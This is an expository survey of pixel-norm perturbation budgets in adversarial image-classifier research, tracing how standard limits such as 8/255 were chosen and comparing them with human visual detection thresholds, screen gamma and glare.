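# Pixel-Norm Perturbation Budgets and Human Visual Detection Thresholds

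## Pixel norms, perturbation budgets and visual thresholds

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make an image classifier err. It is usually small enough that a person can still recognise what the image shows. Most researchers who build such attacks, or defences against them, limit the size of the change using a pixel norm, a single number calculated from the differences between the original image and the altered one. A common limit for colour photographs lets every colour value rise or fall by up to 8 steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. Papers write this limit as 8/255, and many describe any change within it as imperceptible.

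That description is a claim about people, but a norm is calculated from an image file. Comparing the two requires some vocabulary from machine learning (the norms and the problem that an attack solves) and some from the study of vision, where the central idea is the threshold at which people start to see a change.

### Images as lists of numbers

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, these are whole numbers from 0 to 255. One step on this scale is called a level and equals 1/255 of the full range. To simplify calculation, researchers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1 and put them in a single list $x$, as Carlini and Wagner do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). A 32×32 image gives a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a 299×299 image, the input size of one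 widely used photograph classifier, gives 268,203.

If $x'$ is the altered image, the perturbation is the list of differences $x' - x$, and a norm boils that list down to one number. For any $p$ above zero the formula is

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_p = \left( \sum_{i} |x'_i - x_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

Three members of this family, two of them limiting cases, account for most of the literature:

- L0 is the number of values that changed, however much each of them changed. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves it the same.)
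- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change: square every difference, add up the squares, take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$.

Conventions differ on whether L0 counts altered pixels or altered colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so changing all three colour values of one pixel counts as 1 rather than 3.

When a perturbation changes $s$ values by the same amount $a$, the formula simplifies to $a\,s^{1/p}$, which Sen, Zhu and colleagues use in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). This form makes the differences between the norms easy to see, as two changes to a 32×32 colour image illustrate. The first turns a single pixel from black to white, which moves three values by 1. The second raises all 3,072 values by 8/255, which is possible if none starts above level 247.

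| | One pixel, black to white | All values up by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (values changed) | 3 | 3,072 |
| L2 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.031 |

The white pixel and the whole-image shift have L2 norms within half a percent of each other. The shift changes 1,024 times as many values, each by about 1/32 as much, and L2 grows with the square root of the number of values changed, so the two factors nearly cancel. The white pixel is smaller by a factor of 1,024 in L0 and larger by a factor of about 32 in L-infinity. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 therefore permits the shift but not the white pixel. An L0 limit of three values permits only the white pixel, and an L2 limit of 1.75 permits both.

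None of the three formulas takes into account where the changes are or whether they raise or lower the values. Raising a random half of the 3,072 values by 8/255 and lowering the rest by the same amount, instead of raising them all, leaves every entry in the right-hand column unchanged, but it gives the picture a fine grain instead of making it brighter. The L2 norm also depends on the size of the image. The same 8/255 shift has an L2 norm of 1.74 at 32×32 pixels and 16.2 at 299×299, so an L2 limit means little unless the number of values in the image is known.

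### The attack problem

The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation an attack may use in a stated norm. With the classifier fixed, the attacker looks for the altered image on which it does worst:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. The attack succeeds when the label changes. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, state the usual definition as three conditions: the classifier labels the original correctly, it labels the altered image differently, and the distance between the two images is at most ε. Some attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, instead search for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. They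 give a distance for each image, whereas attacks with a fixed budget give a success rate.

Two methods of solving the fixed-budget problem are common in the field. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), determines whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, then moves it by the full ε in that direction in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and after each one moves any value that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses the same maximisation as the inner step of a training method, which finds the worst allowed perturbation of each training image and then adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss on the perturbed image.

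Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes work. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of $n$ values, with weights of average size $m$, a perturbation that moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of values, while the L-infinity norm stays at $\varepsilon$. For a 32×32 colour image and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about $96m$. Turning one pixel from black to white has almost the same L2 norm but shifts the score by only about $3m$ if the pixel's three weights are of average size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply, and they used FGSM to demonstrate this.

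An attacker under an L-infinity limit thus has a strong incentive to change nearly all the values by nearly the full amount, so the changes in the finished images tend to be close to the budget. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which reports attacks on models that answer questions about pictures, the largest change was exactly 8/255 under every condition, and the averages were just below it.

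### Detection thresholds

People do not pass from never seeing a change to always seeing it at one exact size. Show an observer the same faint change many times and he will catch it on some trials and miss it on others, and the share of catches climbs gradually as the change grows. The curve of performance against size is the psychometric function. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, give its common form:

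$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(x; \alpha, \beta)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the strength of the stimulus (here, the size of the perturbation), no longer an image. $F$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, with α setting its position and β its steepness. The floor, γ, is how often an observer who sees nothing gives the response that counts as a detection. The lapse rate, λ, is how often people miss even obvious changes, through inattention or a slip of the finger. The detection threshold is the perturbation size at which performance reaches a stated level, usually halfway between floor and ceiling.

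The floor depends on the task. In a forced-choice task, the observer must pick the perturbed image out of $m$ images, so blind guessing is right $1/m$ of the time. With two images, the floor is 50% and the halfway point between the floor and 100% is 75%. Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, reach the same 75% from the usual definition of the just noticeable difference (JND), the size of change that half of the observers detect. The other half guess, and half of their guesses are right. With three images, the floor drops to 33% and the halfway point to 67%.

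*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), a paper on adding noise to photographs of faces so that image generators cannot learn to imitate the person, includes a small user study that gives three points on the curve. Participants chose among three options and were right 35% of the time at a budget of 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. The score at 4/255 is about what guessing would give. The score at 8/255 is a little short of halfway between guessing and a perfect score, which puts the threshold for these faces somewhat above 8/255. This estimate is rough because the study used only 30 pairs of images at each budget, but the results illustrate that people can sometimes see perturbations below the threshold.

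In a yes/no task the observer sees one image at a time and reports whether someone has perturbed it. The floor is now the false-alarm rate, the share of unperturbed images that the observer calls perturbed, and it reflects temperament and instructions as much as eyesight. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*, separate the two with a standard measure of sensitivity:

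$$d' = z(\text{yes rate, change present}) - z(\text{yes rate, change absent})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Their paper plots observers of equal sensitivity with false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%. For a change at which $d'$ is 1, the formula gives yes rates of about 17%, 39% and 77%. An experimenter who took "yes" on half the trials as the threshold would conclude that the cautious observer hardly sees the change and that the trigger-happy one sees it easily, when the same signal reaches both.

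The percentage of adversarial images that people flagged is therefore close to uninformative unless the experimenter also showed them clean images and counted how many of those they flagged. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that allows for this. Each of 330 participants judged ten sets of five images, with each set containing a clean image and versions of it perturbed at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. The overall percentage of correct answers would still mislead, because four in five images were perturbed and a participant who called every image perturbed would score 80%. Lesmes and colleagues note that most vision laboratories prefer forced choice for this reason, although yes/no estimates that aren't corrected for false alarms vary only a quarter to a half as much for the same number of trials.

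Thresholds depend just as much on whether the observer can see the reference image, the unperturbed original. An observer who has it can look for differences, while one who doesn't has to decide whether grain belongs to the photograph, and would probably mistake a uniform brightening by 8 levels for a slightly longer exposure. *Hide and Seek* (2022) varied the reference across three groups in its user study. One group saw each original beside its altered version, another saw only three other clean images from the same dataset, and the third had nothing to compare. False alarms are possible even with a reference. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) had participants view pairs of images for five seconds and then call them identical or different, and some pairs showed the same image twice.

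The most demanding comparison alternates the two versions in the same place. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes a flicker test that is an international standard for judging whether compression is visually lossless. The observer sees the original beside an image that switches between the original and the altered version, often eight times a second, and picks the one that does not flicker. Differences that nobody would find by glancing from one picture to the other can show up as a shimmer. A perturbation may be imperceptible in a lone image on a web page but visible under flicker, so a claim of imperceptibility must specify the viewing conditions before anyone can test it.

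### What the norm ball is supposed to contain

The norm ball around an original image contains all the images within ε of it. Calling a budget imperceptible in the full sense assumes that the ball contains all the changes people cannot see and no others. Sen and colleagues' 2019 paper states this assumption as a hypothesis that an experiment can refute. The hypothesis is that there is some $p$, the same for all images, and a radius for each image, such that a typical observer notices no difference when the $p$-norm of the change is below the radius and notices one whenever it reaches the radius. Because each image can have its own radius, this is weaker than what a study assumes when it applies 8/255 to every photograph, which requires one radius to work for all of them.

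Few of the people who developed the standard methods defended the assumption in that form. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric measures human similarity perfectly and left finding a good one to later work. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and named fuller notions of it as a direction for research. Recent papers differ. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on attacks against classifiers that read marks on ballots, treats perturbations up to 8/255 as imperceptible on screen. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, uses budgets of 8/255 and above but declines to call them imperceptible, because an L-infinity limit alone does not measure how much an image is distorted. The 2026 paper on vision-language models likewise calls its 8/255 perturbations small but does not claim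 they are invisible.

According to Sharif and colleagues, the assumption requires closeness in the norm to be both sufficient and necessary for two images to look alike. A visible change inside the ball disproves sufficiency, and an invisible change outside it disproves necessity.

In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) show that an L-infinity budget of 8 levels can include visible changes and exclude invisible ones. On a photograph of a panda, people began to notice an FGSM pattern at 4 levels, so they could see changes in the upper half of the budget. On a photograph of a cat, they did not notice a change to a small central block of pixels until it reached 35 levels. The classifier began to misclassify the cat as a lynx at 20 levels, so attacks between 20 and 35 levels could succeed unseen, and a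 defence built around the budget would not consider them.

Sen and colleagues think that defending against visible changes inside the norm ball wastes effort on fictitious threats. That follows if the attacker has to get past a human inspector. But if nobody inspects the image, or if it still plainly shows a panda, a classifier that mislabels it has still failed.

Small rotations and shifts lie much further outside. Sharif and colleagues cite two 32×32 examples, a dog and a horse, that still look much like their originals. In each, more than 3,000 of the 3,072 values differ, the L2 distance is at least 15.8 (the maximum possible is 55.4), and at least one value has changed by 0.87 of the full range. Whether these changes are invisible again depends on the reference image. A viewer who saw the original and shifted dog alternate in place would notice the change at once, but a viewer with no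 original to compare would have little reason to suspect anything.

Adjusting ε does not fix this. Lowering it excludes more visible changes but also more invisible ones, and raising it admits more of both. A budget can include every invisible change and exclude every visible one only if all kinds of image change become noticeable at the same value of the norm.

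## How the standard budgets were chosen

A direct way to set a budget for invisible perturbations would be to show people perturbed images and find the perturbation size at which they begin to notice a change. Of the papers whose budgets later work followed, only one tested people, and it asked them to name what they saw rather than say whether the image had changed. Other budgets were based on what the authors could see, on how well an attack or training method worked at a given size, on precedent, or, in one case, on the precision of image files. Several have no stated reason.

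Three datasets recur in this history. MNIST contains 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

### The smallest change that works

The paper that gave adversarial examples their name set no budget. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest L2 change that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label, and then reported how large the change turned out to be. For 64 ImageNet photographs and a classifier called AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065. Their formula for distortion, which they state for MNIST, is the root-mean-square change:

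$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}{n}}$$

If the same formula and a scale from 0 to 1 apply to the photographs, a typical colour value moved by about 1.7 levels.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) described its adversarial changes to images as "hardly perceptible". The evidence was the researchers' own inspection of the altered images, which the paper printed beside the originals with the differences magnified tenfold. The paper also assumed that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what an image shows, so it treated invisibility as a guarantee of the correct label and did not argue for the label separately.

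The digits needed much larger changes. Across six MNIST classifiers, the average distortion that brought accuracy down to zero ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or 15 to 36 levels. Szegedy and colleagues also showed digits under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range from black to white. People could hardly read these digits, but a classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly, so the size of a change was already a poor guide to its effect on people or classifiers.

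### One level for photographs, 64 for digits

FGSM requires choosing ε in advance. To suggest a starting point, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that an 8-bit file discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range. They argued that a classifier therefore should not respond to a perturbation whose every element is smaller than that. This argument is based on the precision of a camera or file rather than on human eyesight.

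The panda image in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon after the attack, uses an ε of 0.007. According to the caption, this is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be 1.8 levels. The caption does not give the range of the converted values, but if they ran from −1 to 1, one level would be 2/255, or about 0.0078, which is close to the stated ε. The panda's budget is therefore best read as one level, an eighth of the later standard for CIFAR-10.

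Goodfellow and colleagues called the change imperceptibly small, again based on their own inspection. They were probably right, since Sen and colleagues later found a detection threshold of 4 levels for such a pattern on a picture of a panda. But that result supports a budget of one level for that kind of picture, not budgets of 8 or 16.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a budget of 0.25 for MNIST, or 64 gray levels, and justified it in a footnote. The digits are nearly binary, with each pixel standing for ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with values anywhere within a band 0.5 wide, which is what a change of 0.25 in either direction produces. The footnote adds that people can read such images "without difficulty". The change is plainly visible when a black background rises to a quarter of full brightness, and the footnote does not claim otherwise. It justifies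 the budget on the grounds that the digit stays readable, based partly on the structure of the data and partly on the authors' own reading of the images.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a budget of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and gave no reason. The images had been preprocessed to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the budget is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Converting it to pixel levels requires the details of the preprocessing.

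### A cap on the number of pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced an L0 attack, which changes a few pixels by as much as possible. On MNIST, it repeatedly picks the two pixels whose brightening most favours the attacker's target digit and sets both to the maximum, until the classifier gives the wrong answer or 14.5% of the pixels have been altered. The researchers based this cap on the success rate. Within it, 97.1% of attacks succeeded, and raising it further gained little. The average successful attack changed 4% of the pixels, or 32 of 784.

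The same paper reports the only study of people in this early literature. Its 349 participants, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, looked at original and altered images and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. They correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more pixels changed.

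The 14.29% figure matches the attack's cap and may not be a measured human threshold. The attack changes pixels in pairs, so a 14.5% cap on a 784-pixel image allows at most 112 changed pixels, or 14.29%. This suggests that the study compared images inside the cap with images outside it and did not search for the point at which recognition fails. The paper also concludes from the participants' answers that people cannot perceive the perturbation. But participants were never asked whether they could see it, and a person can correctly read a 3 while seeing a hundred bright specks around it.

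By 2016 researchers were using all three norms, and Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each. They did so because most existing work had used one of the three, and because defensive distillation, the defence they set out to break, had been claimed to be secure under two of them. Their attacks minimise the change and so needed no budget, but Carlini and Wagner clearly followed precedent in choosing the norms.

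### Sixteen levels for photographs

The budget of 16 levels on ImageNet goes back to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio studied whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed with a phone. They first tested perturbations of 2 to 128 levels on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest sizes. Accuracy then stayed nearly constant up to 32 levels and fell to almost zero by 128, where the noise also made the images unrecognisable to people.

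For the rest of the study, the researchers kept perturbations at 16 or below for two reasons. People would perceive such perturbations "only […] as a small noise (if perceived at all)", and the attacks already caused plenty of errors at that size. The first reason rests on the researchers' own inspection and allows that the noise may be visible. The second concerns how difficult the attack is.

A year later, Google Brain ran a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference in which teams submitted attacks and defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), by the team that won both attack tracks, reports that the organisers set the size of the perturbation, which ranged from 4 to 16 levels.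 The upper end matches the limit in the 2016 study, whose three authors all worked on the competition, so the organisers probably followed that precedent.

Later papers dropped the hedge. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on competition attacks, gives the range of 4 to 16 and presents the limits on attackers as a way to ensure that distortions were visually imperceptible. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) takes 16/255 as the competition's bound and doubles it to 32/255, about an eighth of the full range, for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label. It calls the results at both sizes still imperceptible and cites its own figures as evidence. In the small study of protected face photographs described earlier, people picked out the perturbed image 88% of the time at 16/255. The noise in that study came from a different method, so the comparison is loose, but the result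 does not support the claim.

### 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10

The two budgets that defences have copied most come from Mądry and colleagues, who used 0.3 for MNIST and 8 levels for CIFAR-10. In the main text, they give no reason for either number beyond the general aim of capturing perceptual similarity.

The footnote on ink comes close to giving a reason for 0.3. Under this budget, a black pixel can rise to at most 0.3 and a white one can fall to no lower than 0.7, so the two remain distinct. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can then succeed. That is a reason to rule out budgets above 0.5, but not to choose 0.3 over 0.25 or 0.4.

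Training difficulty might explain why the MNIST budget was set at 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports attempts to retrain the MNIST classifier at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, which failed at every budget above 0.3. The paper describes this as understandable because the distortion is clearly perceptible at those sizes, though it's hard to see why visibility to people should stop a network from learning. Other researchers suggested training difficulty as a reason after the budget had been chosen.

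There is even less evidence for why 8 levels was chosen for CIFAR-10. The value falls within the range used in the NIPS competition, but that range applied to much larger photographs. Mądry and colleagues' best classifier got 87% of clean images right and 46% under their strongest attack at this budget. A task that is hard but not hopeless is a useful test for new defences, which may help to explain why the number lasted. That is a guess, and it concerns how hard classifiers are to train rather than what people see.

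### How benchmarks fixed the numbers

Once other groups had trained classifiers at these budgets, anyone who wanted to compare results had to use the same budgets. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They compared their results with the accuracy each paper had reported, which is meaningful only at the budget that paper used. They therefore tested most of the CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 and three at 0.031 (7.9 levels), which is presumably 8/255 rounded.

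Croce and Hein's tables also list five CIFAR-10 classifiers, from papers published in 2019 and 2020, at an L2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet they list only two, one at 4/255 and one at an L2 budget of 3, both from a 2019 work by Engstrom and colleagues. The main text doesn't discuss why any of these values is the right one. Croce and Hein were testing whether published defences held up at the budgets originally claimed for them, and precedent is a good reason to use those values for that purpose.

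The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then made some of these values into rules. It set budgets of 8/255 and, in L2, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. It set no L2 budget for ImageNet, and the paper lists no L2 classifiers for that dataset. The ImageNet L2 budget of 3 comes from the AutoAttack paper, although people sometimes treat the two sources as a single standard.

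Croce and colleagues take their thresholds from the literature, and write that researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget. The ink footnote supports this for digits. It's harder to find such a choice for 8/255, since Mądry and colleagues wrote of perceptual similarity but did not use either that or label preservation to justify the number. In the same paper, Croce and colleagues contrast norm-bounded perturbations with common corruptions, everyday damage to images, which "are not imperceptible". The budgets therefore have to keep perturbations imperceptible as well as preserve the label, but the paper cites no measurement for either. It also repeats a criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, used excessively large perturbations, but does not say at what size a perturbation becomes excessive.

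Leaderboards make the standard budgets hard to change. RobustBench tests classifiers at the budgets their developers used in training, and developers who want to be ranked have a strong reason to train at the budgets it tests. Its CIFAR-10 list includes a defence designed to adapt the radius to each image, but ranks it at the same fixed radius of 8/255 as every other entry.

Recent work still uses the same budgets. The 2025 attacks on ballot readers and the 2026 attacks on vision-language models both used 8/255, and the 2025 study of face photographs tried 4, 8 and 16. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones, still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. The idea that a small norm makes a change invisible has also persisted. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces adversarial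 examples as pictures that look identical to the human eye and, in the next sentence, restates this mathematically as a very small norm.

| Budget | Dataset | Early source | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, no fixed limit | ImageNet, MNIST | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Change is hardly perceptible | Own inspection |
| L-infinity 0.007 (about 1 level) | ImageNet | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Smallest bit of an 8-bit file | File precision, outside the four kinds |
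| L-infinity 0.25 (64 levels) | MNIST | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Digits stay readable | Own inspection |
| L-infinity 0.1, preprocessed | CIFAR-10 | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | None | None |
| L0, 14.5% of pixels | MNIST | *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, 2015 | Success rate levels off | Attack difficulty |
| L-infinity 16 levels | ImageNet | Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | Small noise at most; attacks succeed | Own inspection and attack difficulty |
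| L-infinity 0.3 (76.5 levels) | MNIST | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None for the number | None |
| L-infinity 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None for the number | None; precedent from 2020 |
| L2 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | In use by 2019 | Earlier literature; label should stay the same | Precedent |
| L-infinity 4/255 | ImageNet | In use by 2019 | Earlier literature; label should stay the same | Precedent |
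| L2 3 | ImageNet | In use by 2019 | None in Croce and Hein | Precedent |

No budget in the table has a measurement of visibility as its stated reason.

### Converting between L2 and L-infinity budgets

An L2 budget of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 apply to the same CIFAR-10 images, but the numbers can't be compared as they stand. If a perturbation of L2 length ε spreads evenly over $n$ values, each value moves by

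$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ of the full range, or } \frac{255\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ levels.}$$

An L2 budget allows the largest average change per value when the perturbation is spread evenly over all $n$ values. For CIFAR-10, where $n$ is 3,072, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows an average change of at most 2.3 levels per value. Conversely, a perturbation that changes all $n$ values by the full L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$ has an L2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

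| Budget | Image | Highest average change (levels) | Largest change to one value (levels) | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8 | 1.74 |
| L2 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 127.5 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity 4/255 | ImageNet at 224×224 | 4 | 4 | 6.1 |
| L2 3 | ImageNet at 224×224 | 2.0 | 255 | 3 |
| L-infinity 0.3 | MNIST | 76.5 | 76.5 | 8.4 |

The L2 budgets are stricter when the change is spread over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly allows less than a third as much change per value as an L∞ budget of 8/255. But the same L2 budget allows a change of 18 levels throughout a 4×4 block of pixels if the rest of the image is unchanged. Neither budget contains the other, so a classifier that withstands one may fail under the other. On ImageNet, an L2 budget of 3 spread evenly allows a change of 2 levels per value in a 224×224 image and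 1.5 in a 299×299 image. Concentrated instead, it allows three pixels to change from black to white.

An L2 budget allows a change to be concentrated in a few pixels, which can affect the correct label as well as visibility. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST classifier against L2 perturbations and noted that at a length of 4.5 even a person could be confused. Their L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows an L2 length of up to 8.4, almost twice as much, but only by changing every pixel by 0.3, which is too little to turn black into white. An L2 budget of 4.5 changes each pixel by only 41 levels if spread evenly, but it can also switch 20 pixels completely from black to white, which is enough to add a stroke to a digit if they are well placed.

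## Screens, viewing distance and image size

Software may round a stored colour value, compress it or blend it with its neighbours before the screen turns it into light. The room then adds reflections, and viewing distance determines how large each pixel looks. A pixel norm measures none of these effects, so the same file, perturbed by the same 8 levels, can appear to one viewer as a coarse pattern with strong contrast and to another as a fine pattern with weak contrast.

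### From levels to light

The light from a screen is not proportional to the stored value. On an ideal screen with a gamma of 2.2, a grey pixel with the value $v$ emits

$$L(v) = L_{\max}\left(\frac{v}{255}\right)^{2.2}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the light from a white pixel, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Grey 128, about halfway up the scale, emits only 22% as much light as white. Grey 32 emits 1%.

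The gamma figure of 2.2 dates from cathode-ray tubes. *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet* (Stokes, Anderson and colleagues, 1996) proposed it as the basis of sRGB, a common definition of what colour values on the web should look like. Hewlett-Packard had tested monitors of many brands and found an average gamma of 2.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The proposal later became an international standard.

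To find the contrast of a perturbation, take a flat grey patch in which some pixels rise by $a$ levels and their neighbours fall by $a$. The contrast is the difference between the two amounts of light divided by their sum:

$$C = \frac{L(v+a) - L(v-a)}{L(v+a) + L(v-a)}$$

Around grey 32, a change of plus or minus 8 levels gives pixel values of 40 and 24, which emit 1.70% and 0.55% as much light as white. The contrast is the difference divided by the sum, 1.15/2.25, or 51%. The same change gives a contrast of 14% around grey 128 and 8% around grey 224.

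| Change (levels, up and down) | Around grey 32 | Around grey 128 | Around grey 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 27.0% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 50.9% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 83.6% | 27.0% | 15.6% |

For small changes the contrast is about $2.2\,a/v$, so it depends on the size of the change relative to the grey value. One level at grey 32 has the same contrast as 4 levels at grey 128 and nearly as much as 8 levels at grey 224. An L-infinity budget counts these as changes of 1, 4 and 8. (Contrast is not yet visibility, since the contrast that people need also depends on brightness.)

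*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) suggests a budget that would partly follow this pattern. It scales the L2 limit with the image's L2 norm, on the conjecture that the eye responds to the ratio of power between image and perturbation. On a flat grey patch, the ratio of the two norms is $a/v$, so fixing the ratio nearly fixes the contrast. But in a photograph with deep shadows and bright sky, one ratio covers the whole image, so the attacker can concentrate the entire perturbation in the shadows.

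The column for grey 32 is the least certain, because real screens differ most near black. The exact sRGB curve, which the International Color Consortium (the industry body for colour profiles) lists in its registry, has a short straight segment at the dark end. Turned round to give light $C$ from a stored value $C'$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

$$C = \begin{cases} C'/12.92 & C' \le 0.04045 \\ \left(\dfrac{C' + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4} & C' > 0.04045 \end{cases}$$

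With this curve, the contrast of 8 levels around grey 32 is 40% instead of 51%, while the contrasts around grey 128 and grey 224 hardly change. A pure power curve gives 47% around grey 32 with a gamma of 2.0, and 55% with a gamma of 2.4.

All of these figures also assume that the red, green and blue values change together, but in an attack they need not. On an sRGB screen, green supplies about 72% of the light of white, red 21% and blue 7%. If the attack raises green wherever it lowers red and blue, more than half of the difference in light cancels, and the contrast around grey 128 falls from 14% to 6%. The pattern then also varies in colour, which this measure of contrast does not include.

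### Peak brightness and glare

Turning up the brightness of a screen in a dark room multiplies the light from every pixel by the same factor, so the contrast stays the same. In a lit room, the screen also reflects light towards the viewer. The reflection adds the same amount $R$ to light and dark pixels alike, which leaves their difference unchanged and increases their sum:

$$C_{\text{glare}} = \frac{L(v+a) - L(v-a)}{L(v+a) + L(v-a) + 2R}$$

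Stokes and colleagues give two values for this reflected light, based on a screen whose white is 80 cd/m². In a dim room of 64 lux they put it at 1% of white, and in a typical office of 200 lux at 5%. For a change of 8 levels the contrasts are then:

| Patch | No glare | Dim room (1%) | Office (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey 32 | 51% | 27% | 9% |
| Grey 128 | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| Grey 224 | 8% | 8% | 7% |

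Glare removes most of the contrast in the shadows and almost none in the highlights. In the office, the dark patch no longer has the strongest pattern of the three. A perturbation in the dark parts of a photograph may therefore be easy to see on a screen at night and much fainter on the same screen the next morning.

The brighter a screen's white, the smaller the reflection is relative to it. If the same office light falls on a screen with a white of 250 cd/m², the reflection drops from 5% of white to 1.6%, and the contrast around grey 32 recovers to 21%. According to Stokes and colleagues, the surfaces of older and cheaper monitors could reflect up to 20% of the light in the room. If such a monitor scattered that light evenly, the office reflection would be about 16% of an 80 cd/m² white, and the contrast around grey 32 would be 3%.

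### Rounding, bit depth and compression

Attack software usually calculates fractional pixel values, but an 8-bit file stores only whole levels. Saving the image therefore rounds each value by up to half a level. This hardly affects a perturbation with a budget of 8 levels, but it can considerably change very small ones.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), say that an ordinary 8-bit PNG file cannot store the perturbation that made classifiers take a panda for a gibbon, because it is smaller than one level. Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the panda paper, which supports reading the panda's budget as about 0.9 of a level. However, if the original values were whole levels, rounding would turn each change of 0.9 into a full level rather than delete it. Software that drops the fraction instead of rounding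 would lose every increase and turn every decrease into a full level.

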